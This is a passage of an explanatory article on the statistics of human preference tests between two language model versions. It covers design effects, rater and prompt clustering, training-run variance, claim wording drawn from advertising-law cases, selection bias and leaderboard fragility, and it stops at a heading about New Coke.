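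Extra judgments of the same prompts soon add little information. With 100 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, the test can't provide more information than 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 independent preferences, however many raters judge each prompt. Detecting a 3-point margin with 90% power takes 2,920 independent preferences, so the developer would need at least 292 prompts even with unlimited raters.

A developer can estimate the design effect by comparing the variance of the prompts' observed shares with the variance that chance alone would produce. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this for repeated verdicts by language models. With ten judgments per prompt, chance gives a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the observed standard deviation is 22, the design effect is about 1.9. A simpler method is to treat the 100 prompt shares as the data. Their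 average has a standard error of 22 / √100 = 2.2 points, which already accounts for the clustering.

A ρ from a study that scored answers one at a time should not be used for a preference test. *Who Gets Named* (2026) had four models answer each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt had a ρ of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. The study doesn't apply this correction when it compares models, because all four answered the same prompts and differences between prompts largely cancel. The same happens in a preference test, since a hard prompt is hard for both models. The test's ρ therefore reflects only how much the preference for the new model varies between prompts.

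### More prompts or more raters?

Each judgment also belongs to a rater. Suppose 50 people gave 20 stated preferences each, and differences in taste give judgments by the same person a correlation of 0.05. Splitting the variance into components gives

variance of the share ≈ 0.25 × (ρₚ/P + ρᵣ/R + (1 − ρₚ − ρᵣ)/N),

where P, R and N are the numbers of prompts, raters and preferences, and ρₚ and ρᵣ are the correlations within a prompt and within a rater. The formula assumes that every prompt and every rater supplies an equal number of judgments. The design effect is now 1 + 9 × 0.1 + 19 × 0.05 = 2.85, the 1,000 preferences are worth 351, and the interval runs from 47.8% to 58.2%.

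The table shows other ways to collect 1,000 preferences with the same two correlations.

| Prompts | Raters | Standard error (points) | Equivalent independent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 | 146 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.9 | 168 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.7 | 351 |
| 500 | 50 | 2.3 | 488 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.3 | 476 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.7 | 833 |

Increasing the number of prompts tenfold adds almost nothing with ten raters, because the result still depends on ten people's tastes, but it nearly doubles the value of the data with 200 raters. Adding prompts helps more than adding raters in the same proportion when ρₚ/P is larger than ρᵣ/R.

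Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, showed that a small panel of raters can produce false differences between systems. They fitted a statistical model to 60 people's scores of automatic summaries, then simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. When three people judged all 100 documents, a standard significance test gave a false positive in about 40% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. Even with 60 people, the rate was about 8%. Readers therefore need to know a study's design, but only 26 of the 95 published evaluations that Steen and Markert surveyed described theirs in full.

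A study with three workers badly needs more people, but they need not all read the same texts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that a common design, three workers and 100 items, could reliably detect only large differences, and recommended more workers per item. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of judgments, it is better to give each person different documents than to have several people judge the same ones. Their advice on the number of judgments per item seems to conflict, but both findings fit the formula.

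Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion about machine translation. They repeatedly simulated studies by sampling professional translators' ratings and checked whether significant differences in one study had the same direction in the next. They recommend rating each document once rather than half as many documents twice, and giving all raters an equal share of the work. They warn that other tasks may have different sources of noise. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that extra items help more than extra ratings when the measure is a count of wins, though some other measures benefited from as many as 100 raters per item.

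Raters can form clusters too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that they often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. The design effect accounts for the precision lost to the resulting correlation, but not for a bias that the whole workforce shares. That bias would remain in the average however many raters the vendor supplied.

### How food testers handle repeated tastings

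Sensory scientists face the same problem when each person tastes the products several times. The ordinary binomial test assumes that responses are independent and that the chance of choosing a product is the same on every trial. Bi, Templeton-Janik and colleagues (2000) note that the second assumption often fails, and use the beta-binomial model instead. It gives each person their own probability of preferring the new product, drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ. If a rater states m preferences, the number that go to the new model has variance

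mμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1)γ].

Here γ (gamma) plays the same role as ρ. At 0 the statistical model reduces to the binomial, and at 1 each rater picks the same language model every time. With μ = 0.53 and γ = 0.05, raters' true shares have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

The variance beyond the binomial amount is called overdispersion. Lee and O'Mahony (2006), in *Sensory Difference Testing*, warn that ignoring it can produce many false positives. The sensR package fits the statistical model from a table with one row per person. Its *betabin* function corrects for guessing by default, according to the documentation. That suits a triangle test, where nobody's true success rate should be below one in three. A developer should turn the correction off for preference tests, because a rater who likes the old language model can have a true rate of preferring the new one well below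 one half.

A value of γ from someone else's panel is of little use. *Sensory difference tests overdispersion and warm up* found significant overdispersion when more and less sensitive judges were in the same group, but not after a warm-up had improved the less sensitive judges' performance. Cubero Castillo, Ramírez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018), in *The beta-binomial*, ran four experiments with 200 consumers each and rearranged the results into samples of 28 to 100 people, keeping the total near 200 tests. As the number of people in the sample increased, overdispersion tended to rise when product differences were small and fall when they were large. They conclude that overdispersion depends on which consumers are in the sample.

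The beta-binomial model handles one kind of cluster, but a test of language models has at least two. Linander (2018), in *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, adds a term for each taster to Thurstone's model. With another term for each prompt, it becomes

P(rater j prefers the new model on prompt k) = Φ((μ + bⱼ + cₖ)/√2).

In this formula, μ is the average difference in liking between the models, expressed as a d′. The term bⱼ is how far a particular rater departs from that average, and cₖ is how far a particular prompt does. The analyst estimates how widely these departures vary. In the example, the raters' departures have a standard deviation of about 0.4, nearly four times the average difference of about 0.11.

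Linander also simulated the effect of ignoring tasters in the analysis, with 25 tasters comparing eight products with a control over two sessions. When tasters varied a lot and products only a little, a statistical model with taster terms detected the product differences 57% of the time, and one without them 12%. Ignoring tasters hid real differences in these simulations, whereas Steen and Markert found that it created false ones. This is because Linander tested whether the eight products differed from each other, and every taster tried all eight, so a taster's general liking for the control cancelled out. In a test of one new language model against one old one, a rater's leaning towards the old model doesn't cancel out, and ignoring it makes the result look too certain.

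### Why Arena's votes look independent

Lee checked Chatbot Arena for clustering and found almost none. Allowing for correlation within prompts left the typical standard error unchanged, with a median ratio of adjusted to unadjusted errors of 1.000. Lee concludes that Arena's comparisons are hard to resolve because the margins between models are small, not because the judgments are correlated.

This result was inevitable because almost every Arena prompt has only one judgment. When m = 1, the design effect is 1 for any ρ, so we can't infer from the result how strongly people agree on a prompt. Lee also grouped votes only by prompt, not by visitor, so the check would miss the influence of someone who voted hundreds of times.

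A developer with 50 raters and 100 prompts can't rely on this result, because the judgments are clustered by both rater and prompt. Using each prompt only once, as Arena does, avoids the clustering by prompt.

### Agreement on an item and precision of the average

Researchers often add raters until they agree well on each item. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how the reliability of an average grows with the number of raters, k:

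reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of a single rater. With the 0.24 for a single reader in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, the formula gives 0.49 for three readers and, for nine, the 0.74 that the study found.

Nine readers make sense if the goal is a dependable score for each response, for instance to label data for training. They waste money if the goal is to find out which of two models people prefer. Suppose a developer can afford 900 preferences and ρ is 0.1. If nine people judge each of 100 prompts, the design effect is 1.8 and the data are worth 500 independent preferences. If one person judges each of 900 prompts, clustering by prompt costs nothing. Better agreement makes the repeated judgments even less useful. With a ρ of 0.24, the nine-reader design would be worth only 308, because the ninth opinion mostly repeats the first eight.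 (The 0.24 from the study describes scores of single responses, so the figure for preferences could be quite different.)

Raters can therefore agree little on individual items and still produce a precise overall result. Steen and Markert's raters had agreement of only 0.18 to 0.43 on individual summaries. Yet when the researchers split the data into halves with different raters and documents, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. In Riley and colleagues' study, the English–Chinese translators agreed less than the English–German ones about single documents (0.29 against 0.40) but more about the overall ranking of the systems (0.85 against 0.69).

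Repeated judgments are worth buying when prompts are expensive. The most economical number per prompt is about

m = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a prompt / cost of a judgment).

If the correlation between judgments of the same prompt, ρ, is 0.1 and a new prompt costs as much as a judgment, the best number of judgments per prompt, m, is three. If a lawyer must write each prompt and that costs ten times as much as a judgment, m is between nine and ten. A developer with a large stock of real users' prompts pays almost nothing for another one and should collect only one judgment on each.

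### The luck of the draw in a response

Some of the apparent difference between prompts comes from the particular answers the models happened to give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from which questions were chosen, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. The two variances add up to the total variance.

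Wang compared many pairs of models on automatically scored benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually the larger source of noise. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models typically need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analyst treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

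People can't mark answers that cheaply, since each new pair of responses needs another judgment. But a developer who uses a prompt ten times can generate a fresh pair each time at almost no extra cost, instead of showing everyone the same one. Suppose 0.04 of the ρ of 0.1 comes from the prompt and 0.06 from the sampled responses. Ignoring raters' tastes, fresh pairs then reduce the design effect from 1.9 to 1.36, so the 1,000 preferences are worth 735 independent ones instead of 526. That split is invented, and Wang measured only right-or-wrong tasks, so the saving for preferences could be smaller.

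Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduce this noise in another way. Both models use the same random numbers to pick each word, so neither gets luckier draws. If their scores tend to rise and fall together under the same random numbers, the difference between them varies less:

variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of the scores.

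On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, this method reached the same conclusions with up to 40% fewer samples. It requires models that share a vocabulary of words and word fragments, as two versions of one model often do.

Sharing random draws between the models is a poor choice for a preference test because it changes the result. Suppose the old model answers a true-or-false question correctly 40% of the time and the new model 50%, and raters always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. With separate draws, the new model wins 30% of comparisons and the old one 20%, so the new model's preference share, excluding ties, is 60%. With shared draws, the new model is right whenever the old one is, so it wins 10% of comparisons and loses none, and its share is 100%. The new model leads by 10 percentage points of all comparisons in both cases, but shared draws raise the proportion of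 ties from 50% to 90%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that with three or more models, sharing draws can even change how the models rank.

### Two checkpoints or two recipes?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one training run. The running example compares one new checkpoint with one old one, and more prompts and raters make that comparison more precise. A company can use it to decide which of the two to release, but it isn't enough to show that the change in training caused the improvement, because a second run of either recipe would have started from different random numbers and produced a different model.

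All 1,000 preferences form a single cluster when the claim is about the recipes. Wang notes that training luck, unlike the luck of sampled answers, doesn't act independently on each question, so adding questions can't average it away. Lee shows in an appendix that a single cluster can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent judgments. If the preference share varied between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, ρ would be 0.001, and a million judgments would be worth no more than 1,000 independent ones.

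How much runs differ depends heavily on the task.

- Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained 36 recipes 59 times each. With one recipe for detecting false answers, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell short of the required level, and several did little better than chance.
- In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a larger training set brought a statistically significant improvement in the original runs. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained the models with three new random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.
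- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variance between runs of the same recipe was about twice the sampling noise that papers usually report.
- In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), by contrast, scores varied between three runs by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, compared with gains of about 4 to 6 points.

These studies measured benchmark scores, not human preferences, and many of Choi and colleagues' models were small classifiers. They still show that a developer can't assume variation between training runs is negligible compared with a 3-point margin. Few developers report this variation. Of 198 randomly chosen model descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face, Choi and colleagues found only three that gave results from more than one run.

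A better design is to train several models with each recipe. Suppose the developer trains four new and four old models, pairs each new model with the old one that has the same random seed, and collects 1,000 stated preferences on each pair. Each pair gets its own prompts and raters. If all four pairs shared them, luck in the choice of prompts or raters could shift every result the same way, and the differences between pairs wouldn't reveal it.

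| | Consistent runs | Erratic runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 55% | 61% |
| Pair 2 | 51% | 47% |
| Pair 3 | 54% | 58% |
| Pair 4 | 52% | 46% |
| Average share | 53% | 53% |
| Test statistic (3.18 needed) | 3.3 | 0.8 |

The new models win 2,120 of 4,000 preferences in both columns, and an analyst who pooled the votes would call both results highly significant. When the four shares in each column are treated as the data instead, the consistent runs support a claim about the training change, but the erratic runs show only that some new models beat some old ones. The threshold for significance is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because four numbers are too few to estimate their spread well.

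Matching runs by seed can remove some of the luck that both recipes share. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calculated the gain for each of five seeds and found an average of 0.089 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so no single lucky run explains it. If the runs aren't matched, three per recipe are too few for a rank test, which uses only the order of the results. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the test's p-value can't fall below 0.10 even when every new run beats every old one. With four runs each, the minimum is about 0.03.

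Extra training runs can reduce the standard error more than extra judgments. Suppose the share of preferences for the model with the training change varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Ten thousand independent preferences on one pair would then estimate the effect of the change with a standard error of about 2.1 points, while one thousand spread over four pairs would bring it to about 1.9.

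Few developers can afford to train their largest model eight times. One option is to repeat only the stage they changed, starting each run from the same base model, but the claim then covers only that base. This can leave out most of the variance between runs. *GSLM2* (2026) found that early training of the audio encoder accounted for about 67% to 98% of that variance in its speech models, depending on the measure. Another option is to repeat the whole recipe on a smaller model, which helps if the large one behaves similarly. At the least, a developer can train the old recipe a second time and have raters compare the two old models. If raters preferred one of them 53% of the time, that would be a clear warning that a similar result for the new recipe could come from variation between runs.

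Developers who train several models may bias the comparison by releasing the best one. If preference share varies across runs of the new recipe with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of four runs will score about 1.5 points above their average. Comparing that run with a single run of the old recipe would produce half of the 3-point margin through selection alone. In two of the model descriptions that Choi and colleagues read, developers stated that the released model was the best of three runs and reported only that run's score.

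## What can be claimed from a preference of 53 percent?

A developer who has tested only one checkpoint of each model may still want to announce that people prefer the new one. Whether the 530 to 470 result supports the announcement depends on how the announcement is worded. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (2022), which helps US companies back up advertisements about how a product tastes, smells or feels, covers three kinds of comparison.

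- A superiority claim is that people prefer the product to a rival, or to an earlier formula of the same brand ("now more cleaning power than before").
- An unsurpassed claim is that the other product is not better. Medical researchers test a similar claim called non-inferiority, which is that the new product is not worse by more than a limit fixed in advance.
- An equivalence claim is that any difference is too small to matter in practice.

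The table applies these claims to the example, using limits of 2 points for non-inferiority and 5 points for equivalence. The results assume that the 1,000 stated preferences are independent, so a design effect above 1 would weaken all of them.

| Claim about the new model's true share | p-value | At the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| It differs from 50% (two-sided superiority test) | 0.058 | Not shown |
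| It is above 50% (one-sided superiority test) | 0.029 | Shown |
| It is above 48% (non-inferiority) | 0.0008 | Shown |
| It is between 45% and 55% (equivalence) | 0.10 | Not shown |

### Better, or no worse

The two superiority tests use the same votes. The two-sided test counts splits at least as uneven as the observed one in favour of either model, while the one-sided test counts only those in favour of the new model. With 1,000 preferences, the new model needs 532 to pass the two-sided test and 527 to pass the one-sided test.

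A one-sided test is defensible if the developer would keep the old model after either a draw or a clear loss, and chooses the test before seeing any votes. Someone who waits to see which model is ahead and then runs a one-sided test in that direction has a 5% chance of a false positive in each direction, or 10% in total. A developer who planned a two-sided test and got 530 votes can't switch to a one-sided test and then call the result significant.

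The non-inferiority result is much stronger. If the new model's true share were only 48%, it would get 530 or more preferences less than once in a thousand tests. That is enough for a developer who has a cheaper or faster model and only needs to know that users won't mind the change. But the limit needs a justification, because with a limit of 10 points, a new model that lost 430 to 570 would still count as non-inferior, although raters clearly preferred the old one.

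A developer can test for both claims without a stricter threshold. ASTM allows a company to test the unsurpassed claim first and the superiority claim second, each at the full 5% level, because any result that supports superiority also supports the unsurpassed claim. If only the second test fails, the company can still make the first claim. It has to document the procedure before collecting data.

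### Showing that two models are equivalent

A superiority test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally good. The first edition of ASTM's *Standard Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (1998) warned that products with no significant difference are not necessarily identical. If the example had only 100 stated preferences, split 53 to 47, the p-value would be 0.55. The true share could easily be 46% or 60%, so this result would not be good evidence that the models are equal.

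To claim equivalence, the developer has to rule out differences large enough to matter. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which *Equivalence testing* (Castura, 2010) credits to Westlake and Schuirmann in the 1980s. With limits of 45% and 55%, the developer can claim equivalence if one test shows that the true preference rate is above 45% and the other shows that it is below 55%.

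1. Test whether the true share is above 45%. The statistic is (0.53 − 0.45) / 0.0158, or about 5.1, which is well over the 1.645 that a one-sided test needs.
2. Test whether the true share is below 55%. The statistic is (0.55 − 0.53) / 0.0158, or about 1.3, which is too low.
3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. Here the second one fails.

Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits gives the same answer more quickly. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the two one-sided tests each leave 5% outside it, one at each end. In the example it runs from 50.4% to 55.6%, so the developer can't rule out that users prefer the new model by more than 5 points. Any result from 476 to 524 would have passed.

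Showing that two models are equivalent takes a lot of data. If the models really are equal, the developer needs about 1,080 stated preferences for a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 6,800 for equivalence within 2 points.

A result can also show both superiority and equivalence. If 5,300 of 10,000 preferences favored the new model, the 90% interval would run from 52.2% to 53.8%. The developer could then say that people prefer the new model and that its share of preferences is less than 5 points above 50%.

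### Putting 53% on other scales

The same result looks more or less impressive depending on the scale.

| Scale | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preference share | 53% | 49.9% to 56.1% |
| Extra wins per 100 stated preferences | 6 | −0.2 to 12.2 |
| Odds of winning | 1.13 to 1 | 1.00 to 1.28 |
| d-prime | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| Elo points | 21 | −1 to 43 |

Elo is the chess rating scale that Arena uses for its scores. The difference in points between two models is

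400 × log₁₀(share / (1 − share)).

Even this conversion depends on how ties are counted. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). With ties split that way, the new model's share is 52.4% and its lead is 17 points. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, two identical copies of one model also finished 17 points apart.

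D-prime is useful for comparing results from different kinds of test, and Elo for placing a model among many others. Neither helps much in deciding whether to release the new model. A count of wins and losses per 100 judgments, ties included, is more useful for that decision. Of every 100 judgments in the example, about 42 favour the new model and 38 the old one, for a net gain of 4.8. A user would therefore need to ask roughly 21 questions for a net gain of one preferred response.

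The developer can compare that gain with its cost. If the new model adds $1 to the cost of 1,000 responses, that dollar buys 48 more wins than losses, or about 2 cents per net win. But the count gives every preference the same weight. A new model could win 530 times because its tone is a little warmer and lose 20 times because it recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, and its net wins would not justify releasing it.

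### One mild preference or two opposed groups?

A share of 53% can come from very different populations. Every user might choose the new model 53% of the time, or half of the users might choose it 73% of the time and the other half 33%. Replacing the old model would leave everyone slightly better off in the first case, but would make half of the users noticeably worse off in the second.

The two cases look identical if each rater gives only one judgment, but repeated judgments separate them because people with strong tastes keep choosing the same model. The table shows the expected results if 100 raters each state ten preferences, all on different prompts.

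| Times a rater prefers the new model | Everyone leans slightly | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 7.9% of raters | 23.5% of raters |
| 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 61.1% |
| 0 to 2 | 3.7% | 15.4% |

Two preferences per rater can be enough. The probability that both go to the same model is

μ² + (1 − μ)² + 2V,

where μ is the overall share and V is the variance of the raters' own true shares. If everyone leans slightly, V is zero and the probability is 50.2%. With the two opposed groups, V is 0.04 and the probability is 58.2%. Among 500 raters, the developer would expect about 251 matching pairs in the first case and 291 in the second. Chance moves that number by only about 11 either way, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. The price is some precision in the overall share.

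Each rater's prompts have to come at random from the whole collection. Otherwise, a programmer who judges only coding answers may seem to strongly prefer the new model in general when the model is only better at code. Raters should also not see the same pair twice, because they could repeat their first answer from memory.

Finding that groups exist doesn't show who belongs to them. A developer could search the results by age, country, occupation and so on until some group shows a clear preference, but with 20 separate groups and two equally good models, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. ASTM therefore tells companies to plan subgroup analyses before the test and to recruit enough people for them. The 1998 edition of its guide let a company follow up an unplanned finding by repeating the test with new members of the subgroup, at least as many as before. The company could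 make the claim if both sets of data supported it.

### What advertisers have to show

Food and household brands have argued for years about how to word such results. In the United States, many of these disputes go to the National Advertising Division, which investigates claims as part of the advertising industry's system of self-regulation. An advertiser has to show a reasonable basis for its claim. The challenger then has to show that this evidence is fatally flawed or produce stronger evidence. Several of the division's decisions would apply easily to claims about a chatbot.

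Procter & Gamble had advertised that "more women prefer" its Olay soap to the leading white bar. According to *NAD Recommends P&G Modify, Discontinue Certain Claims for Olay Ultra Moisture Bar* (2015), the National Advertising Division asked the company to add "among those who expressed a preference", which excludes people with no preference. The overall results had not met ASTM's standard for an unqualified claim, according to *Advertisers in the Ring* (2015), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The division also asked the company to drop the claim that "even Dove bar users" preferred Olay, because the study had defined regular Dove users poorly and included too few of them.

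In the example, only 530 of the 1,250 judgments, or 42%, favoured the new model, so "most people preferred the new model" would be false. "Among those with a preference, 53% chose the new model" accurately describes the sample, though a reader might still take it as a claim about all users.

ASTM's handling of ties has changed. Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, explains that under the 1998 edition an interviewer asked people to pick a product and accepted "no preference" only from those who volunteered it. The 2016 edition called for including the option on the ballot. Under both editions, analysts then redistributed the ties so that only two categories remained for the analysis.

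The people tested also have to match the people in the claim. Mizkan, which makes Ragu pasta sauce, ran a taste test that met the division's technical criteria, including double-blind tasting, and advertised that "Prego users" preferred Ragu. The division found in *NAD Recommends Ragu Maker Mizkan Discontinue Taste-Preference Claim* that Mizkan had tested the wrong population for that claim, because people could reasonably take "Prego users" to mean those who regularly choose Prego as their favourite.

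The division upheld a later claim that "consumers" preferred Ragu. Mizkan had tested people who used any tomato-based sauce and found a preference for Ragu. The maker of Prego responded with a test of people who used "traditional" sauces, which found no difference in taste. In *NAD Finds Mizkan Can Support Consumer Preference Claim* (2017), the division decided that the broader group suited a claim about consumers in general. Mondaq (2017), a legal news site, adds that Mizkan asked people which sauce they preferred, "if either", and used a 95% confidence level in its analysis.

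A preference claim should also match where the raters live. Malt-O-Meal's maker defended a "national taste test" of its cereals by pointing out that they had a smaller market in the Northeast. The division replied that this didn't mean nobody there ate sweetened cereal, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2014). Likewise, a developer whose raters all write English in Britain and America should not announce that "users worldwide" prefer the new model.

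In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division applied its rules to productivity claims for Microsoft's AI office assistant. It found that the company's study showed people felt more productive, which did not fit a claim about their actual productivity, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. A preference test has the same limitation when a developer wants to claim that a new model is more accurate, because it measures which answers people prefer.

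Public ratings don't establish a preference. A sunscreen maker printed "world's best smelling" above a score of 4.8 out of 5 from 13,457 reviews. Mondaq reports that the division saw this as presenting the reviews as proof of a preference, and recommended changing the advertisement. US federal rules for spirits are stricter about taste tests in advertisements. Under the eCFR's *Comparative advertising*, the test has to follow a scientifically accepted procedure, and the advertisement has to give the name and address of whoever ran the test.

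ASTM's sample sizes are less useful to AI developers than its rules on wording. The 2022 guide gives examples of tests for a national claim, with 40 or 60 consumers in each of eight cities (320 or 480 in total). If 53% of all consumers preferred one product, tests of this size would show a significant preference for it only about 19% to 26% of the time.

### How AI companies report preferences

Reports on language models don't present preference results in a common format. *Command A* gives win rates with ties split evenly, while Prolific's HUMAINE ranking gives each model's probability of being the best. That probability depends on both the size of the lead and the amount of data, so a model with a tiny lead could reach 95% given enough votes.

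Prolific's announcement about three new OpenAI models reported nearly 2,900 conversations. If these were split equally among the three models and about a tenth ended in ties, each model's overall preference share had a margin of error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to place a model roughly among its rivals, but not to establish a small gain over the previous version.

Surge AI's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 was easier to check because the company published the number of conversations and the wins, losses and ties. GPT-4o's lead was not significant, but if the conversations were independent, the 90% interval for its share ran from 49.8% to 55.7%. With that interval, Surge AI could have claimed that GPT-4o was at most 1 point behind GPT-5, if it had planned to test for this. That would have been an interesting result because OpenAI had just replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

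### Why announced margins are too large

The smaller the true margin, the more a developer exaggerates it by reporting only significant results. Suppose the new model's true margin is 1 point and the test has 1,000 stated preferences. The new model will get the 532 preferences required for significance about 9% of the time, and in those tests its average margin will be 3.9 points, nearly four times the true one. About 5% of all significant results will favour the old model, even though it is worse.

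Choosing among candidates adds to the exaggeration. Suppose a developer trains ten versions that are all exactly as good as the old model, and compares each with it in a separate test of 1,000 stated preferences. The expected result of the luckiest version is

50% + 1.54 × 1.58 points ≈ 52.4%,

where 1.58 points is the standard error and 1.54 is how many standard errors the highest of ten results lies above the average. In 27% of such searches, at least one version will get 530 preferences or more. The running example would then be unremarkable, and a reader who heard only about the winner would have no way of knowing.

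*The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Chatbot Arena of giving large companies an advantage by letting them test many model versions privately and publish only the best score. Arena's operators disputed this, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

One remedy is preregistration, which means recording the plan where others can later check it before collecting any judgments. For this test, the record should include

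- the exact claim, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided
- any limits for non-inferiority or equivalence
- the number of candidates and of judgments, and when the test will stop
- the treatment of ties, exclusions, response length and subgroups.

ASTM similarly calls for the claim to be written before the test, and describes claim testing as confirmatory rather than exploratory. It also requires stricter thresholds when a company tests several attributes and plans to advertise whichever ones succeed. No adjustment is needed if the company will make a claim only when every test succeeds. For the ten candidates, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, so a candidate would need 545 preferences out of 1,000 instead of 532.

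Preregistration prevents hidden choices, but removing the winner's luck requires a fresh sample. The developer picks the best candidate from the first round, then compares only that one with the old model, using new prompts and new raters. If all ten candidates are equal to the old model, the winner's expected share in the second round falls back to 50%. The developer should report the second result alone, since averaging it with the first would bring back half the luck.

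The second round should be larger than the first. If the true share is 53%, a test of 1,000 preferences succeeds about 46% of the time, so two such tests both succeed only about 21% of the time. A developer who requires both to succeed will reject most real gains of this size.

When a second round is too expensive, the developer can shrink the estimate towards the margins that similar changes usually produce:

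adjusted margin = observed margin × T² / (T² + S²).

S is the standard error of the new result, and T is the standard deviation of true margins among comparable training changes. The formula assumes that such changes help about as often as they hurt. If T is 2 points, the adjusted margin is 3 × 4 / (4 + 2.5), or about 1.8 points, and the probability that the new model is ahead at all would be about 93%.

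The developer can estimate T from past tests. If the observed margins in those tests have a standard deviation of 2.55 points, their variance is 6.5. Subtracting the sampling variance of 2.5 leaves 4, so T is 2. The past tests must include those that failed, because successes alone would make large gains look more common than they are. The estimate also depends on how well the developer judges which past changes resemble the new one.

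### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked whether removing a few votes could change which model ranks first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly.

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (about 0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Most of the other vote collections needed more removals to change which model ranked first, but still very few.

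| Votes from people | Removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is sturdier because experts judged carefully written questions. But MT-bench also had only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would make the ranking sturdier too. Their own results show that rankings are fragile when scores are close, and the comparison can't separate this effect from that of the judges' quality.

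Two votes can matter so much because each vote moves a model's Bradley–Terry score in proportion to how surprising it is. If the formula gives a strong model a 90% chance of beating a weak one, a win raises the strong model's score in proportion to 0.1, while a loss lowers it in proportion to 0.9. One unexpected loss therefore cancels nine expected wins. When two leading models are almost level, a couple of such losses can decide which ranks first.

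The new model's lead of 530 wins to 470 is far less fragile than first place on Chatbot Arena was. The test compares only one new model with one old one, so there are no weak opponents, and every stated preference counts the same. Someone would have to remove 61 of the new model's wins, about 6% of all stated preferences, to put the old model ahead.

Removing just three of the old model's 470 wins would make the result statistically significant. A developer who calls 530 wins a failure and 532 a success therefore gives a few votes as much influence as they had on Arena. Reporting the share with its interval avoids this, because removing three votes barely changes either.

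In a two-model test, leaving out whole raters or prompts is more informative than leaving out single votes. If one rater supplied 70 of the new model's wins and none of its losses, the old model would lead 470 to 460 without that rater. The developer should recalculate the share without each rater in turn, then without each prompt, and report whether any omission changes the conclusion.

None of this justifies deleting inconvenient votes. A strong AI judge called the two influential Arena votes atypical, and The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as suggesting that the voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention. They may also have had good reasons for preferring the weaker model's answer. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, which would help distinguish mistakes from unusual opinions without letting an AI judge overrule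 the voter.

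## Does winning a short blind comparison mean the model is better in use?

From 1981 to 1984, Coca-Cola compared a new, sweeter formula with its old one in 25 cities in the US and Canada, and the result was far more decisive than 530 to 470. According to Time's *Fiddling with the Real Thing*, more than 190,000 consumers took part, and the new formula won by 55% to 45%. Even if only a tenth of them compared those two formulas directly, the margin would be about 14 standard errors.

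Coca-Cola launched the new drink, soon known as New Coke, on 23 April 1985 and stopped making the old one that week. By June, 1,500 people a day were calling its hotline, up from 400 before the change, according to the company history *New Coke*. Coca-Cola announced the old formula's return 79 days after the launch.

Small samples and position effects can make a preference share inaccurate. With New Coke, the share may have been accurate and the launch still a mistake.

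### Why New Coke failed

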